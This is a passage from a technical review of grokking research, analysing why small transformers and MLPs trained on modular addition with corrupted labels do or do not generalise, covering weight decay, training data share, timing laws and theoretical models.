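| Batch size | 512 | Full | Full | Full |
| Learning rate | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0 to 20 | Several values | 0.1 |
| Steps | 60,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 200,000 |
| Epochs* | 2,640 (p = 197) or 8,020 (p = 113) | 2,000 | 3,000 | 200,000 |
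| Cumulative decay* | 18 | 0 without decay, 100 at a decay of 5 | 3 times the weight decay | 20 |

The 80% entry for highest corruption counts only filtered networks; the unfiltered ones failed by the standard that Tang and colleagues applied to their transformer. The 20% entry for Doshi and colleagues' transformer may not be its limit, because it is the corruption level in the networks they chose to illustrate periodic embeddings. The clearest contrast is therefore between a transformer that failed at 20% and an MLP that succeeded at 35%.

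### Correct labels available

The corruption fraction does not account for how much of the table a network trains on, so a network with a higher fraction can have correct labels for more of the table. The MLP of Doshi and colleagues trained on half of the pairs, so at 35% corruption it had correct labels for 33% of the table. At 20% corruption, the transformer of Tang and colleagues had correct labels for only 24%.

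Swaroop's results suggest that this matters. Swaroop's two-layer networks also trained on 30% of the table, and at 20% corruption they averaged only 5.2% on the test. They had about four correct labels for every wrong one, as did the transformer that failed, while the MLP that succeeded had fewer than two. At least in these three cases, the share of the table with correct labels predicts which networks generalise, while the ratio of correct to wrong labels doesn't. The results also show that networks other than transformers can fail at 20% corruption.

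The successful MLP had no real advantage in the number of correct labels. Its training set had 3,075, while the failed transformer's had about 9,326 with p = 197 and about 3,072 with p = 113. The share of correct labels can therefore explain the contrast only if a larger table requires more correct labels, and none of these studies tested that with corrupted labels.

The share is even less useful for comparing different tasks. Du and colleagues trained transformers on 40,000 of the 16 million possible sums in their four-digit addition task, or 0.25%. The networks still generalised when up to 10% of the labels were wrong. Ordinary addition can work column by column, and a column has only 100 possible pairs of digits, so even a sample this small covers the cases a network needs.

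Doshi and colleagues varied the training fraction while keeping the corruption fraction fixed, and larger training sets made their networks more tolerant. But a larger training set at the same corruption fraction contains more wrong labels as well as more correct ones. Their grid would allow a cleaner comparison. These three settings have nearly the same share of correct labels (ignoring those restored by chance) but very different shares of wrong ones:

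| Training fraction | Corruption fraction | Table with correct labels* | Table with wrong labels* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 32% | 8% |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 32% | 48% |

If only the correct labels mattered, all three networks should do about equally well. Any decline from the first row to the last would measure the harm done by the wrong labels themselves. Doshi and colleagues did not analyse their results this way.

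### Regularisation

Cumulative decay measures how much a weight would shrink if nothing else changed it. The transformer of Tang and colleagues had a cumulative decay of 18, enough to shrink a weight by a factor of about 66 million. Weight decay therefore had ample time to remove weights the network no longer needed. The default runs of Liu and Lu had a similar total, 20, despite a very different number of epochs.

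The same cumulative decay can still produce different results. Liu and Lu also tried stochastic gradient descent, a simpler training algorithm that doesn't adapt the size of each adjustment. At 30% corruption, the only setting that generalised noticeably had a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.001, which again gives a cumulative decay of 20 over 200,000 epochs. Its test accuracy was fairly low at the end of training but still rising.

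The strength of decay matters separately from the total. With AdamW, updates from the loss usually change a weight by at most about the learning rate per step. Decay balances an update of that size when the weight reaches roughly 1 divided by the weight decay, so each weight has a rough ceiling of 10 at a decay of 0.1, but only 0.2 at a decay of 5. The regularised MLPs of Doshi and colleagues therefore had much less room to store exceptions in large weights.

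Weak regularisation still can't be the whole explanation, because the same MLP generalised at 35% corruption with no weight decay. Regularisation could matter more in transformers, since Nanda and colleagues' transformers needed some even on clean labels. Stronger decay also let the MLP generalise from smaller training sets. Tang and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.1 in their corrupted runs, so their transformer might have generalised at 20% corruption with a higher value.

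*Investigating the impact of low to moderate level label noise* (Singavarapu, 2025), a high-school student's paper, gives a reason to test this. Singavarapu trained MLPs with three hidden layers on 40% of the table and varied the learning rate and weight decay separately. At 10% corruption, the networks generalised with a learning rate of 0.005, but with a rate of 0.001 none of the five runs met the criterion within 50,000 epochs. The lower learning rate also made the decay per step five times weaker.

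Doubling the weight decay appeared to make all five runs fail at 15% corruption, but this result may come from the definition of success. Singavarapu counted a run as successful only if its training accuracy reached 95%. A network that learned the rule and ignored every wrong label would match only about 85% of its training labels, so full inversion would count as a failure. Other researchers would need to repeat these runs and record test accuracy separately before the results could be strong evidence.

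### Loss function and batch size

The loss function is one of the better-isolated explanations. When Doshi and colleagues replaced squared error with cross-entropy, their MLP tolerated less corruption. Tang and colleagues don't state which loss they used, but cross-entropy is the usual choice for this kind of task. If they used it, it put their transformer at a disadvantage compared with the MLP in the main comparison. However, the size of the effect in a transformer is unknown, and Liu and Lu found traces of the rule at 80% corruption in networks that also used cross-entropy.

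Batch size is an unlikely explanation. Doshi and colleagues found that smaller batches improved generalisation and made networks more likely to ignore wrong labels, yet the transformer that failed used small batches, while the MLP that succeeded used its full training set at every step. Each of the transformer's batches contained about 4% of its training set if p = 197, or 13% if p = 113.

Doshi and colleagues did not vary batch size completely alone, though. To keep the number of epochs roughly equal, they gave smaller batches more steps, and they also lowered the learning rate:

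| Batch size | Learning rate* | Steps* | Learning rate times steps* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 64 | 0.005 | 8,000 | 40 |
| 8 | 0.0018 | 64,000 | 113 |

The product of the learning rate and the number of steps roughly limits how far training can move a weight. This product was more than five times as large for the smallest batches as for the largest, so some of the apparent benefit of small batches could come from more training.

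### Width, activation and architecture

Doshi and colleagues varied width with the other settings fixed, as did Liu and Lu. In the two-layer networks of Doshi and colleagues, extra width helped those with ReLU activations but not those with squared activations.

Liu and Lu also compared activation functions. As networks became wider, test accuracy stopped improving in those that used squared activations or GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, but ReLU networks showed no such ceiling in the range tested. Liu and Lu suggest that the symmetry of squared activations and GELU restricts how a network can store wrong labels without damaging the rule. Tang and colleagues used GELU in their transformer, so the activation function may have contributed to the failure. However, the MLP that reached nearly 100% at 35% corruption used squared activations, so a ceiling need not be low. The comparison also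 used two-layer networks without attention, not transformers.

No study isolates the effect of using a transformer. Tang and colleagues trained their transformer and MLP on different shares of the table. Doshi and colleagues used the same modulus and loss for both architectures, but they trained the MLP at ten times the transformer's learning rate and for 2,000 steps instead of 3,000.

Transformers also differ from one another. At a training fraction of 0.8 and 20% corruption, Doshi and colleagues found that adding attention heads made the embeddings more periodic, while weight tying (using the same weights to read in numbers and to score answers) made them less periodic. Depth had no effect on this measure. They did not report whether these changes affected how much corruption a transformer could tolerate.

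Other transformer experiments neither confirm nor contradict a failure at 20% wrong labels when the network trains on only 30% of the table. Du and colleagues stopped at 10%, and Liu and Lu don't give the corruption fraction for the transformer that scored 76.8%.

### Labels redrawn at every step

All the experiments in the first table corrupted the labels once, before training. Other researchers corrupt them afresh at every step, and the same percentage then means something very different. Suppose that p = 97 and a network trains for 2,000 full-batch steps with 50% corruption. Each training pair then appears 2,000 times, with these labels:

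| Training pair | Times with the true answer* | Times with a wrong answer* |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, correct label | 2,000 | 0 |
| Fixed noise, wrong label | 0 | 2,000, always the same answer |
| Fresh noise, any pair | About 1,010 | About 10 for each of the 96 wrong answers |

With fresh noise, the true answer is by far the most common label for every pair, so the network still sees the correct answer for each one and has no lasting exceptions to memorise. This makes 50% fresh noise much easier to tolerate than 50% fixed noise. The network could still memorise the true answers and fail on unseen pairs, as networks do at first on clean labels.

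Label noise can even help if it is redrawn at each training step. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) study a two-layer network that sorts inputs into two classes. Each input has one part that indicates the class and another that is random. When the random part is strong enough, ordinary gradient descent memorises it, and they prove that test error is then at least 24% even as training loss approaches zero. Flipping a new, small share of the labels at each step limits this memorisation while the network learns the part that indicates the class. Test error then becomes very small, although training loss stays high.

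That proof starts with correct labels and flips some at random, so it compares fresh noise with no label noise, not with fixed noise. It also allows only a small share of labels to be flipped, well below the 50% in the example above.

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu et al., 2023) describes a case where fresh noise causes delayed generalisation by itself. A simple linear model predicts numerical values, and training adds a new random error to the target at every step. The model first reaches a solution that fits the original data but predicts new values badly. The random errors keep disturbing its weights, which gradually drift towards solutions where such disturbances change the output less. In this model, those solutions also predict new values well. Training uses no weight decay, so fresh noise can partly replace the regularisation used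 in other experiments.

*T-Grokk* (Tchoutzine, 2026), an unpublished student project, contains the one direct comparison of fresh and fixed noise on modular addition. With 50% corruption and p = 97, test accuracy reached 100% with fresh noise but 95.6% with fixed noise after 20,000 steps. Tchoutzine calls the fixed-noise run a complete failure, although it would count as generalising under the 90% cut-off of Doshi and colleagues. If the 95.6% is reproducible, it would also weaken the explanation based on correct labels, because the fixed-noise network had correct labels for only about 25% of the table, almost the same share as the transformer that failed.

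### Differences that remain confounded

The transformer of Tang and colleagues and the unregularised MLP of Doshi and colleagues differ in every setting in the first table that both teams report. The transformer probably failed partly because it had a smaller share of correct labels, and perhaps also because it was trained with cross-entropy. The published runs can't separate these effects from those of architecture, activation function, modulus, learning rate and training time.

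A useful experiment would train the same transformer on half of the table with 35% corruption, matching the MLP's share of correct labels. If it generalised, the failure at 20% would not show that this transformer tolerates less corruption than the MLP. However, with p = 197 and batches of 512, 60,000 steps would cover only about 1,580 epochs of the larger training set, instead of 2,640. Matching the original number of epochs would take 100,000 steps and raise the cumulative decay from 18 to 30. The experimenter would need to record test accuracy at both 60,000 and 100,000 steps to tell whether the extra correct labels or the extra training made the difference.

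## How long might a network take to generalise?

Even on clean labels, small networks can take from a few hundred steps to about a million to generalise. In the 2022 paper that introduced grokking, Power and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps in most runs. To show how late generalisation can begin, they allowed one network learning division modulo 97 to train for 1,000,000 steps without weight decay. It fitted its training data within 1,000 steps but showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000, so under the usual budget it would have looked like a network that only memorises. It needed nearly 1,000,000 steps to answer the held-out questions almost perfectly.

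One experiment used a budget of 500,000 steps to measure how the time to generalisation depends on the amount of training data. The task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so the full table has 14,400 entries. When around 25% to 30% of the table was used for training, each percentage point removed raised the median time to generalisation by 40% to 50%. At that rate, losing five points would multiply the wait by five to eight. The time to memorise stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the training set shrank. A modest loss of data can therefore push generalisation past the training budget while memorisation still finishes early.

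In one of their tasks, networks had to compute x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. They never generalised within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table with every label correct. Power and colleagues concluded that the networks had found no real pattern, so the data were effectively random to them. A network can therefore fail to generalise within its training budget without any label corruption, though this result doesn't establish whether a longer run would have succeeded.

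### A formula for the waiting time

In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) tried to predict the time to generalisation from the training settings. The networks were multilayer perceptrons with two hidden layers, trained on clean labels for addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. Kataria combined three widths, four training fractions (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.97), four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, for a total of 384 configurations across the two tasks. Each ran once, for up to 150,000 full-batch steps. Training diverged in 28 runs. Of the other 356 runs, 297 reached 95% test accuracy and 59 did not.

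Kataria then fitted a power law to the 297 successful runs:

T ∝ H^(−0.27) · α^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

Here T is the time to generalisation, H the width, α the training fraction, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Each exponent determines how much the time shrinks when the setting doubles:

| Setting | Exponent | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Training fraction | −2.04 | 4.1 times faster |
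| Weight decay | −0.64 | 1.6 times faster |
| Learning rate | −0.50 | 1.4 times faster |
| Width | −0.27 | 1.2 times faster |

The exponent for data is fairly stable. It was −1.95 for addition and −2.12 for division, and it stayed between −1.88 and −2.15 when Kataria varied the accuracy threshold between 85% and 99%. Predictions for individual runs are less accurate. Kataria set aside the runs at one training fraction, fitted a more elaborate version of the formula to the rest, and used it to predict the runs set aside. The typical prediction was off by a factor of about 1.5, and a tenth were off by a factor of more than 2.65.

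The small effect of width may be specific to these networks. Song and Ye found that size had a much larger effect in transformers. The number of epochs needed to generalise was roughly inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 1.11. Doubling a transformer's width nearly quadruples its parameters, so by their formula it should generalise four to five times faster.

Their results also show that "did not grok" can mean that a network generalised without delay. With half the table used for training and p = 197 or 199, no size of transformer that they tried had delayed generalisation in all ten runs, although most of these networks did generalise. With p = 199, 157 of 190 runs generalised without delay, 30 generalised after a delay and 3 remained unresolved.

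### Runs that did not finish

Kataria's power law leaves out the 59 runs that had not generalised by step 150,000. Statisticians call such runs censored, because the experimenter knows only that their time to generalise exceeds the budget. Leaving them out makes slow settings look faster than they are. Suppose half the runs at some setting need 100,000 steps and the other half need 200,000. The true average is 150,000, but only the first half finish within the budget, so the measured average is 100,000. At a fast setting every run finishes and the average is correct, so the difference between fast and slow settings appears too small. Kataria's exponents may therefore understate how much the slower settings delay generalisation.

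When Song and Ye measured how long transformers take to memorise random labels, they also averaged only the runs that finished, which excluded 1,076 of their 4,400 runs.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, uses the unfinished runs as well. A finished run contributes its exact time, while a censored run contributes the fact that its time is longer than the budget. Kataria fitted a common survival model, the Weibull model, to all 356 runs. In this model, the share of networks that have not yet generalised at step t is

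S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k the shape. If k were 1, a network still waiting would be equally likely to generalise at any step, however long it had already waited. Kataria's estimate was k = 1.4, which means that this chance rises with time, by about a third whenever the waiting time doubles. The model agreed with the power law about the direction of every effect. Given two runs, it could tell which would generalise first about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

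The value of k describes how long networks wait before they pass the threshold, not how quickly they pass it, so the rising chance doesn't support Kataria's inference that generalisation speeds up once it has begun. The Weibull model also assumes that every network generalises eventually, because S(t) always falls to zero. It therefore can't establish whether some of the 59 unfinished runs would have memorised forever.

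### Is there a minimum weight decay?

Kataria nevertheless claims that below a weight decay of about 1.0, generalisation is "structurally suppressed regardless of training duration". Nearly all configurations generalised at a decay of 1.0 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorisation is stable below the boundary, so more training would not end it.

The experiments don't support a claim that strong. All the runs ended by step 150,000, so they don't show what happens later. A sizeable share of the networks with weak weight decay did generalise. Kataria repeated one configuration with a decay of 0.1 using five random seeds, and all five networks generalised, after about 13,000 steps on average, less than a tenth of the budget. For five configurations with a decay of 0.3, the average ranged from about 1,100 to 11,100 steps.

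A gradual slowdown could produce much of the apparent boundary. Under Kataria's own power law, reducing weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 makes generalisation take 4.4 times as long. A network that needs 35,000 steps to generalise at a weight decay of 1.0 would need about 153,000 at 0.1, slightly more than the training budget.

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, puts the boundary far lower. Verma trained four-layer transformers on half of the table for addition modulo 97, with 210 runs at different strengths of weight decay. The share of runs that generalised passed one half at a decay of about 0.016, about sixty times lower than Kataria's value. A four-layer perceptron needed about 0.051. Part of the gap between Verma and Kataria is due to their definitions, since Verma's boundary is the point where half the runs generalise and Kataria's is closer to the point where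 nearly all do. Under Verma's definition, Kataria's boundary would probably lie near 0.1.

Verma also links the boundary to the training budget. If generalisation has to wait until weight decay has shrunk the weights almost to their final size, the weakest decay that works in time is

λ_c = 4.6 / (η κ T),

where T is the budget and κ is a measured constant for how fast the weights shrink in practice. The number 4.6 comes from requiring 99% of the shrinkage to be complete. Doubling the budget therefore halves the minimum weight decay. With a budget of 20,000 epochs and κ = 18.6, the formula gives 0.012, close to the measured boundary. This agreement is only rough support, because Verma measured κ on a single run, and two of the five runs examined implied boundaries outside the measured range. But if the argument is even approximately right, a boundary measured with one budget doesn't apply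 to longer training.

Truong, Truong and colleagues derive a similar relationship for the delay between memorising and generalising in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026). Their formula makes the delay inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay. After calibrating it on one setting, they predicted the delays of 26 other runs with an average error of 18%, which is about how much repeated runs at a single setting differed. The delays of the 26 runs spanned a 41-fold range. By this formula, a tenfold weaker weight decay makes the delay ten times longer, compared with 4.4 times in Kataria's results. Kataria omitted unfinished runs, which could account for part of the difference, although Kataria's times also include the steps needed to memorise.

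One of their experiments looks like evidence for a real barrier. When Truong and colleagues removed weight decay or froze the weight norm immediately after memorisation, none of six networks generalised, while all three unmodified networks did. In the later experiments described earlier, Truong and a partly different team held the norm at a chosen value throughout training and concluded instead that a higher norm postpones generalisation. Each additional 10% roughly doubled the wait, or multiplied it by about 4.5 in an attention network without layer normalisation. In the original two-layer network, the fitted curve would make the wait about 40 times longer at a norm 50% above the usual one, though the measured delays began to fall below the curve at about 25%. The six failures could therefore also be censored runs, which ended before the networks had time to generalise.

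### What if the wrong labels were simply missing?

The earlier comparison with clean runs suggested that having fewer correct labels was not the only reason Tang and colleagues' transformer failed at 20% corruption. The timing relationships allow a more precise test. They can be used to estimate how long the same network would need to generalise if it were trained on clean labels for 24% of the table, the share that remained correct.

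With clean labels for 30% of the table, the network generalised after 15,000 to 20,000 steps. For a drop to 24%, Kataria's exponent multiplies this time by (30/24)^2.04, or about 1.58, which gives 24,000 to 32,000 steps, well inside the 60,000-step budget. Power and colleagues, however, measured a 40% to 50% increase in time for each percentage point lost. Over six points, that multiplies the time by between 7.5 and 11.4, so the network would need about 110,000 to 230,000 steps. At that rate, missing labels alone would explain why it failed to generalise within the budget.

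On architecture alone, the second estimate would seem the better one. Power and colleagues used a two-layer transformer with the same width and number of attention heads as Tang and colleagues, whereas Kataria used perceptrons. But both estimates can be checked against the clean runs that Tang and colleagues trained on 20% of the table:

| | Clean labels, 20% of the table | Shuffled labels, 24% correct |
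|---|---|---|
| Predicted from Kataria's exponent | 34,000 to 46,000 | 24,000 to 32,000 |
| Predicted from Power and colleagues' rate | 430,000 to 1,150,000 | 110,000 to 230,000 |
| Observed | 35,000 to 45,000 | More than 60,000 |

Kataria's exponent predicts the timings of the clean runs almost exactly, while the other rate overestimates them by a factor of at least ten. The clean timings alone imply an exponent between 2.0 and 2.1, so the agreement doesn't depend on transferring anything else from perceptrons to transformers.

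Power and colleagues measured their rate on a different task, near the smallest training sets from which their networks generalised in time. Close to such a minimum, removing a little data can greatly delay generalisation. Around 27% of the table, their rate is equivalent to an exponent of roughly 9 to 11. Tang and colleagues' clean transformers evidently weren't that close to their own minimum at 20% of the table, and they would have been further from it at 24%.

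Missing labels alone could delay the corrupted runs beyond step 60,000 only if the exponent were at least 4.9. With that exponent, a network that takes 20,000 steps on 30% of the table would take about 147,000 on 20%, but the observed figure is 45,000 or less. Kataria's prediction errors would be a serious concern without the clean runs at 20%, since multiplying 24,000 to 32,000 steps by 2.65 gives 63,000 to 84,000. Those runs greatly reduce this uncertainty because they used the same transformer and training settings.

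A batch of 512 examples contained about 410 correct labels in the corrupted runs, compared with 512 in a clean run. If progress depends on how many correct labels the network processes, every estimate for the corrupted runs should be 25% higher. The expected time is then 30,000 to 39,000 steps, which is still within the budget.

The timings above are for p = 197, but the corrupted runs may have used a smaller modulus, which is harder to adjust for. Song and Ye's fitted formula suggests that smaller tables take slightly more epochs but far fewer steps, because each epoch contains fewer batches. By that formula, p = 113 should need less than half as many steps as p = 197, which would make it even harder to attribute the failure to missing labels. But Song and Ye fitted the formula to division with half the table used for training, so it may not hold at 24%, where a small table leaves the network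 with few correct labels.

If the runs did use p = 197, the wrong labels probably did more than reduce the amount of correct data. To delay generalisation past step 60,000, they must have multiplied the time it took by a further factor of at least about 1.9 to 2.5. The head start that Liu and Lu found for wrong labels also suggests that wrong labels affect training differently from missing ones.

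This extra delay could also help reconcile the two estimates. If the need to memorise exceptions raises the critical dataset size, correct labels for 24% of the table might be close to the new minimum, even though they would be well above the minimum for a network trained only on correct labels. The steep rate that Power and colleagues found could then apply, and the wait could be several hundred thousand steps. Nobody has measured how the time to generalisation varies with corruption in this transformer, so this is a guess.

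### When more data slows a network down

The comparison assumes that removing correct examples slows generalisation, which holds for modular addition over the range that Kataria tested, but not for every task. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), So, Lee and No trained small transformers for up to 50,000 steps on datasets of different sizes. In one task, the network received two five-letter strings and had to produce a 6 × 6 table of scores for aligning them, a standard calculation in the study of DNA. An answer counted as correct only if all 36 scores were right.

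The networks generalised fastest with an intermediate amount of data and needed more steps on larger datasets. On three-digit multiplication, by contrast, more data sped up generalisation at first and then made little difference. The averages that So and colleagues report include only the runs that reached the accuracy threshold in time. This could make small datasets look better than they are, but it can't have created the slowdown on large ones, since leaving out slow runs would tend to hide it.

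They also attached four random binary digits to each correct answer in the alignment task. These digits followed no rule, so the network could only memorise them. As the dataset grew, the network began to fit the scores before the digits, and memorising the digits took longer. The rule helped with all the scores at once, but the network had to store each set of digits separately.

Wrong labels impose a similar burden, but they also pull the network away from the rule because they replace the correct answer, which random digits leave in place. The experiment by So and colleagues therefore provides evidence that the burden of memorising grows with the dataset, but it doesn't measure how much a contradictory label delays learning the rule.

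Part of the slowdown has been attributed to accidental regularities that make the rule easier to learn from small samples but fade as the sample grows. These appeared in a further task based on simple grids of binary cells, and it isn't clear whether modular addition has anything comparable.

### What five failed runs can show

Tang and colleagues normally trained five networks per setting, each with a different random seed. Suppose they did so at 20% corruption and none of the five generalised by step 60,000. If each network has a chance q of generalising by then, the chance that all five fail is (1 − q)⁵, which is about 5% when q = 0.45. Five failures out of five are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 45%.

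Verma reports the same kind of limit for several settings in which none of ten runs generalised. Verma's method gives an upper limit of 27.8% for ten failures, and would give 43% for five. With the simpler calculation above, an experimenter would need 29 failures and no successes to bring the limit below 10%.

Even then, the limit would apply only to success by step 60,000. More seeds reveal little about later steps, because networks with the same settings often generalise at similar times. When Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each, the times within a configuration typically varied by about 8%, although one configuration varied by 68%. All five corrupted transformers could therefore fail even if the budget was only slightly too short. Suppose such networks would generalise at step 70,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 10%. If the times followed a bell curve,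 all five would miss the 60,000-step limit about two times in three, even though nearly all such networks would generalise by step 85,000.

Raising the weight decay would be a quick way to test the effect of more steps. Training for 60,000 steps at a decay of 1.0 corresponds to about 260,000 steps at the 0.1 that Tang and colleagues used, according to Kataria's exponent, or 600,000 according to the inverse relationship of Truong and colleagues. But stronger decay also encourages networks to ignore wrong labels, so a network might generalise for that reason and not because of the extra effective time.

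Training for longer at the original settings avoids this ambiguity and would need little computing time. Each run by Tang and colleagues took 8 to 10 minutes on a laptop graphics processor. At the same speed, extending the budget tenfold to 600,000 steps would take about an hour and a half per network, or seven to eight hours for all five seeds.

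## Can memorisation be permanent, and how could one tell?

Memorisation can be permanent in some models simple enough to solve exactly. Whether it can be permanent in a transformer trained on corrupted labels is an open question, because a run that ends with low test accuracy has three possible explanations. Generalisation may be late, and the network would learn the rule with more training. Memorisation may be stable, and the network would not learn the rule even with more training at the same settings. Or the network may contain the rule but still fail the test, because noise caps its accuracy or memorised content masks the right answers, as in the networks that Swaroop rebuilt.

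These explanations can overlap. A masked rule could still emerge later if training removes whatever is masking it.

### A boundary between late and never

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2025) studies a linear classifier that sorts points into two clouds, which lie on opposite sides of the origin along one axis. Each point's position in d other directions is random. The correct rule uses only the first axis, but the classifier can also memorise its N training points by fitting their random positions in the other directions.

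Flipping one cloud through the origin puts both on the same side and makes the problem easier to write down. The classifier is then right about a point whenever

r + w·x > 0,

where r is its weight on the informative axis, x is the point's position in the d random directions and w is the list of weights on those directions. If the random positions have a spread of σ, test accuracy depends only on the ratio of r to σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. It is 84% at a ratio of 1 and 95% at a ratio of 1.64. To approach 100%, r has to outgrow w without limit.

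Beck and colleagues prove that this depends on whether the training data are linearly separable from the origin, meaning that some w classifies every training point correctly even with r = 0. If such a w exists, r and w grow together forever, their ratio settles at a fixed value, and test accuracy never reaches 100%. If no such w exists, making w too large would put some training point on the wrong side, so w stops growing while r continues to grow, and the classifier eventually generalises perfectly.

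For random points, the boundary is at d/N = 1/2. By Wendel's 1962 theorem, the chance that N random points in d dimensions are separable equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 coin tosses. With 100 points, the chance of separability is about 2% in 40 dimensions and 98% in 60. As N grows, the share of heads gets closer to one half, so the chance of separability rises more abruptly around d/N = 1/2.

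Just below the boundary, the classifier always generalises eventually, but the wait can be arbitrarily long. The training points are then almost separable, so w becomes very large before it stops growing, and r has to become larger still. But r grows only as the logarithm of training time, because the loss provides less and less push as the classifier becomes more certain. Beck and colleagues also solved a simplified version with two training points, in which a single parameter plays the part of d/N. With a learning rate of 0.01, and noise strong enough for w to reach its final size almost at once, their equations give these times:

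| Ratio d/N | Final σ‖w‖ | r needed for 95% test accuracy | Steps to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.49 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 100,000 |
| 0.499 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 5.3 million |
| 0.4999 | 8.5 | 14.0 | 240 million |

All the labels in this model are correct, and the noise is in the positions of the points. If a label were wrong, the rule would get that example wrong, and the loss on it would increase with r. So r could no longer outgrow w without limit, and the clean division between perfect generalisation and permanent overfitting would disappear.

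### Accuracy with a ceiling

Noisy labels can limit accuracy even with enough data to learn the rule. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) trained one linear model to copy the numerical outputs of another, and counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a threshold ε.

With clean labels, the outcome depends on the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. If this ratio is below 1, the copy eventually becomes perfect. If it is above 1, the examples contain no information about some directions, and training never corrects the errors there. With 1,500 inputs and 1,000 examples, a third of the initial squared error remains permanently. Here too, the delay between fitting the training data and generalising grows without limit as the ratio approaches 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the paper's formula puts this delay at about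 700 steps for a ratio of 0.5, 56,000 for 0.9 and 10.5 million for 0.99.

Random errors in the training labels cause an error in the copy that more training doesn't remove. Accuracy levels off at 68% if the remaining mean squared error is ε, and at 38% if it is 4ε. Levi and colleagues mention this only briefly and treat the remaining error as a constant, but by a standard least-squares result it is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the ratio of inputs to examples. The same label noise therefore leaves 99 times as much error at a ratio of 0.99 as at 0.5, so accuracy levels off at its lowest when ρ is close to 1, which is also when generalisation takes longest.

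The ceiling would work differently in modular addition, where small errors in the scores don't matter unless they change which candidate scores highest.

### Fitting the wrong labels first

In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (2023), Xu, Wang and colleagues prove that a network can fit wrong labels first and generalise later. Their data form four clusters, one at each end of two perpendicular axes. The two clusters on one axis belong to one class and the two on the other axis belong to the other, an arrangement called XOR. They flip a small, constant fraction of the training labels.

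After one training step, a two-layer ReLU network fits every training label, including the flipped ones, but classifies only half of new points correctly. At this stage it acts like a linear classifier, which assigns opposite labels at opposite ends of an axis and so can't correctly classify both clusters on that axis, since they share a label. It still fits the training set because the data have so many dimensions that each point has a direction almost to itself, which the network can use to store that point's label. In later steps, the neurons turn towards the cluster centres and test accuracy approaches 100%, while the network still fits all the flipped labels.

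Fitting wrong labels first therefore doesn't make memorisation permanent. Liu and Lu observed the same order in modular addition.

However, with n training examples, the proof applies only up to step √n, which is step 100 for 10,000 examples. After that, the flipped labels might have more influence on what the network learns. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) cites two analyses of other shallow networks in which fitting the noisy labels eventually makes generalisation worse. The paper also proposes that large image networks with competitive accuracy don't benefit from stopping early, even with extensive label noise, so the harm may be specific to the shallow networks.

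### Too few examples to determine the rule

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), explain why a training set can be too small for a network to generalise, however long it trains. They studied ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, which has 55 different pairs if order doesn't matter. Their network gives each number a position in space, adds the positions of the two inputs and passes the result to a decoder, which produces the answer.

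Suppose the training set contains 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 1 = 2. If the decoder gives the same answer only for the same input, then the positions of 0 and 2 must add up to twice the position of 1, which puts 1 halfway between them. Likewise, 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 4 put 2 halfway between 1 and 3. The numbers 0 to 3 are then evenly spaced on a line, and the network can answer sums it has never seen. The number 3 could be anywhere if 2 + 2 were missing and no other pair of examples constrained its position.

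According to their theory, a random training set usually determines the whole line once it contains about 40% of the pairs, and experiments showed a transition at about the same point. Below this threshold, the line usually has a loose part that training never fixes in place. Above it, the time needed to form the line is inversely proportional to the rate at which the loosest part settles, which is low just above the threshold. At their learning rate of 0.001, a rate of 0.1 corresponds to roughly 30,000 steps and a rate of 0.01 to roughly 300,000. The experiments checked only whether networks formed the line within 10,000 steps, so the prediction that some never generalise comes from the theory.

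Liu and colleagues used only correct labels, but in their picture wrong labels would add false constraints. Each constraint comes from two examples with the same label. For example, if the training set gave 0 + 2 the answer 3, that example and 1 + 2 = 3 would together require 0 and 1 to have the same position. A constraint is almost always false if either label is wrong, so about 19% of constraints would be false at 10% corruption, 36% at 20% and 58% at 35%. Yet Doshi and colleagues' network generalised at 35%, so a majority of false constraints doesn't always prevent a network from learning the rule. The false constraints may largely cancel out because they pull in random directions.

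### Later proofs and possible traps

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) give what they describe as the first proof of grokking from start to finish, covering early overfitting, a long period of poor generalisation and eventual generalisation. They point out that the XOR proof doesn't establish a lasting delay, since the network could begin to generalise as early as the second step. They also don't count the work of Beck and colleagues as a rigorous proof of grokking, but this objection concerns the delay and doesn't affect the separability result.

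Xu, Vardi and Safran's proof is for linear regression with more weights than training examples and correct labels. The examples determine only part of the weights, and only weight decay removes the random starting values from the rest. The delay is therefore inversely proportional to the weight decay. With their default settings and a decay of 0.0001, the lower bound on the time to generalise is about 12,000 steps, and with a tenth of that decay it is about 120,000. Without weight decay, the starting values would remain forever. They leave label noise as an open problem and warn that, with their methods, very weak decay might prevent generalisation altogether when labels are noisy.

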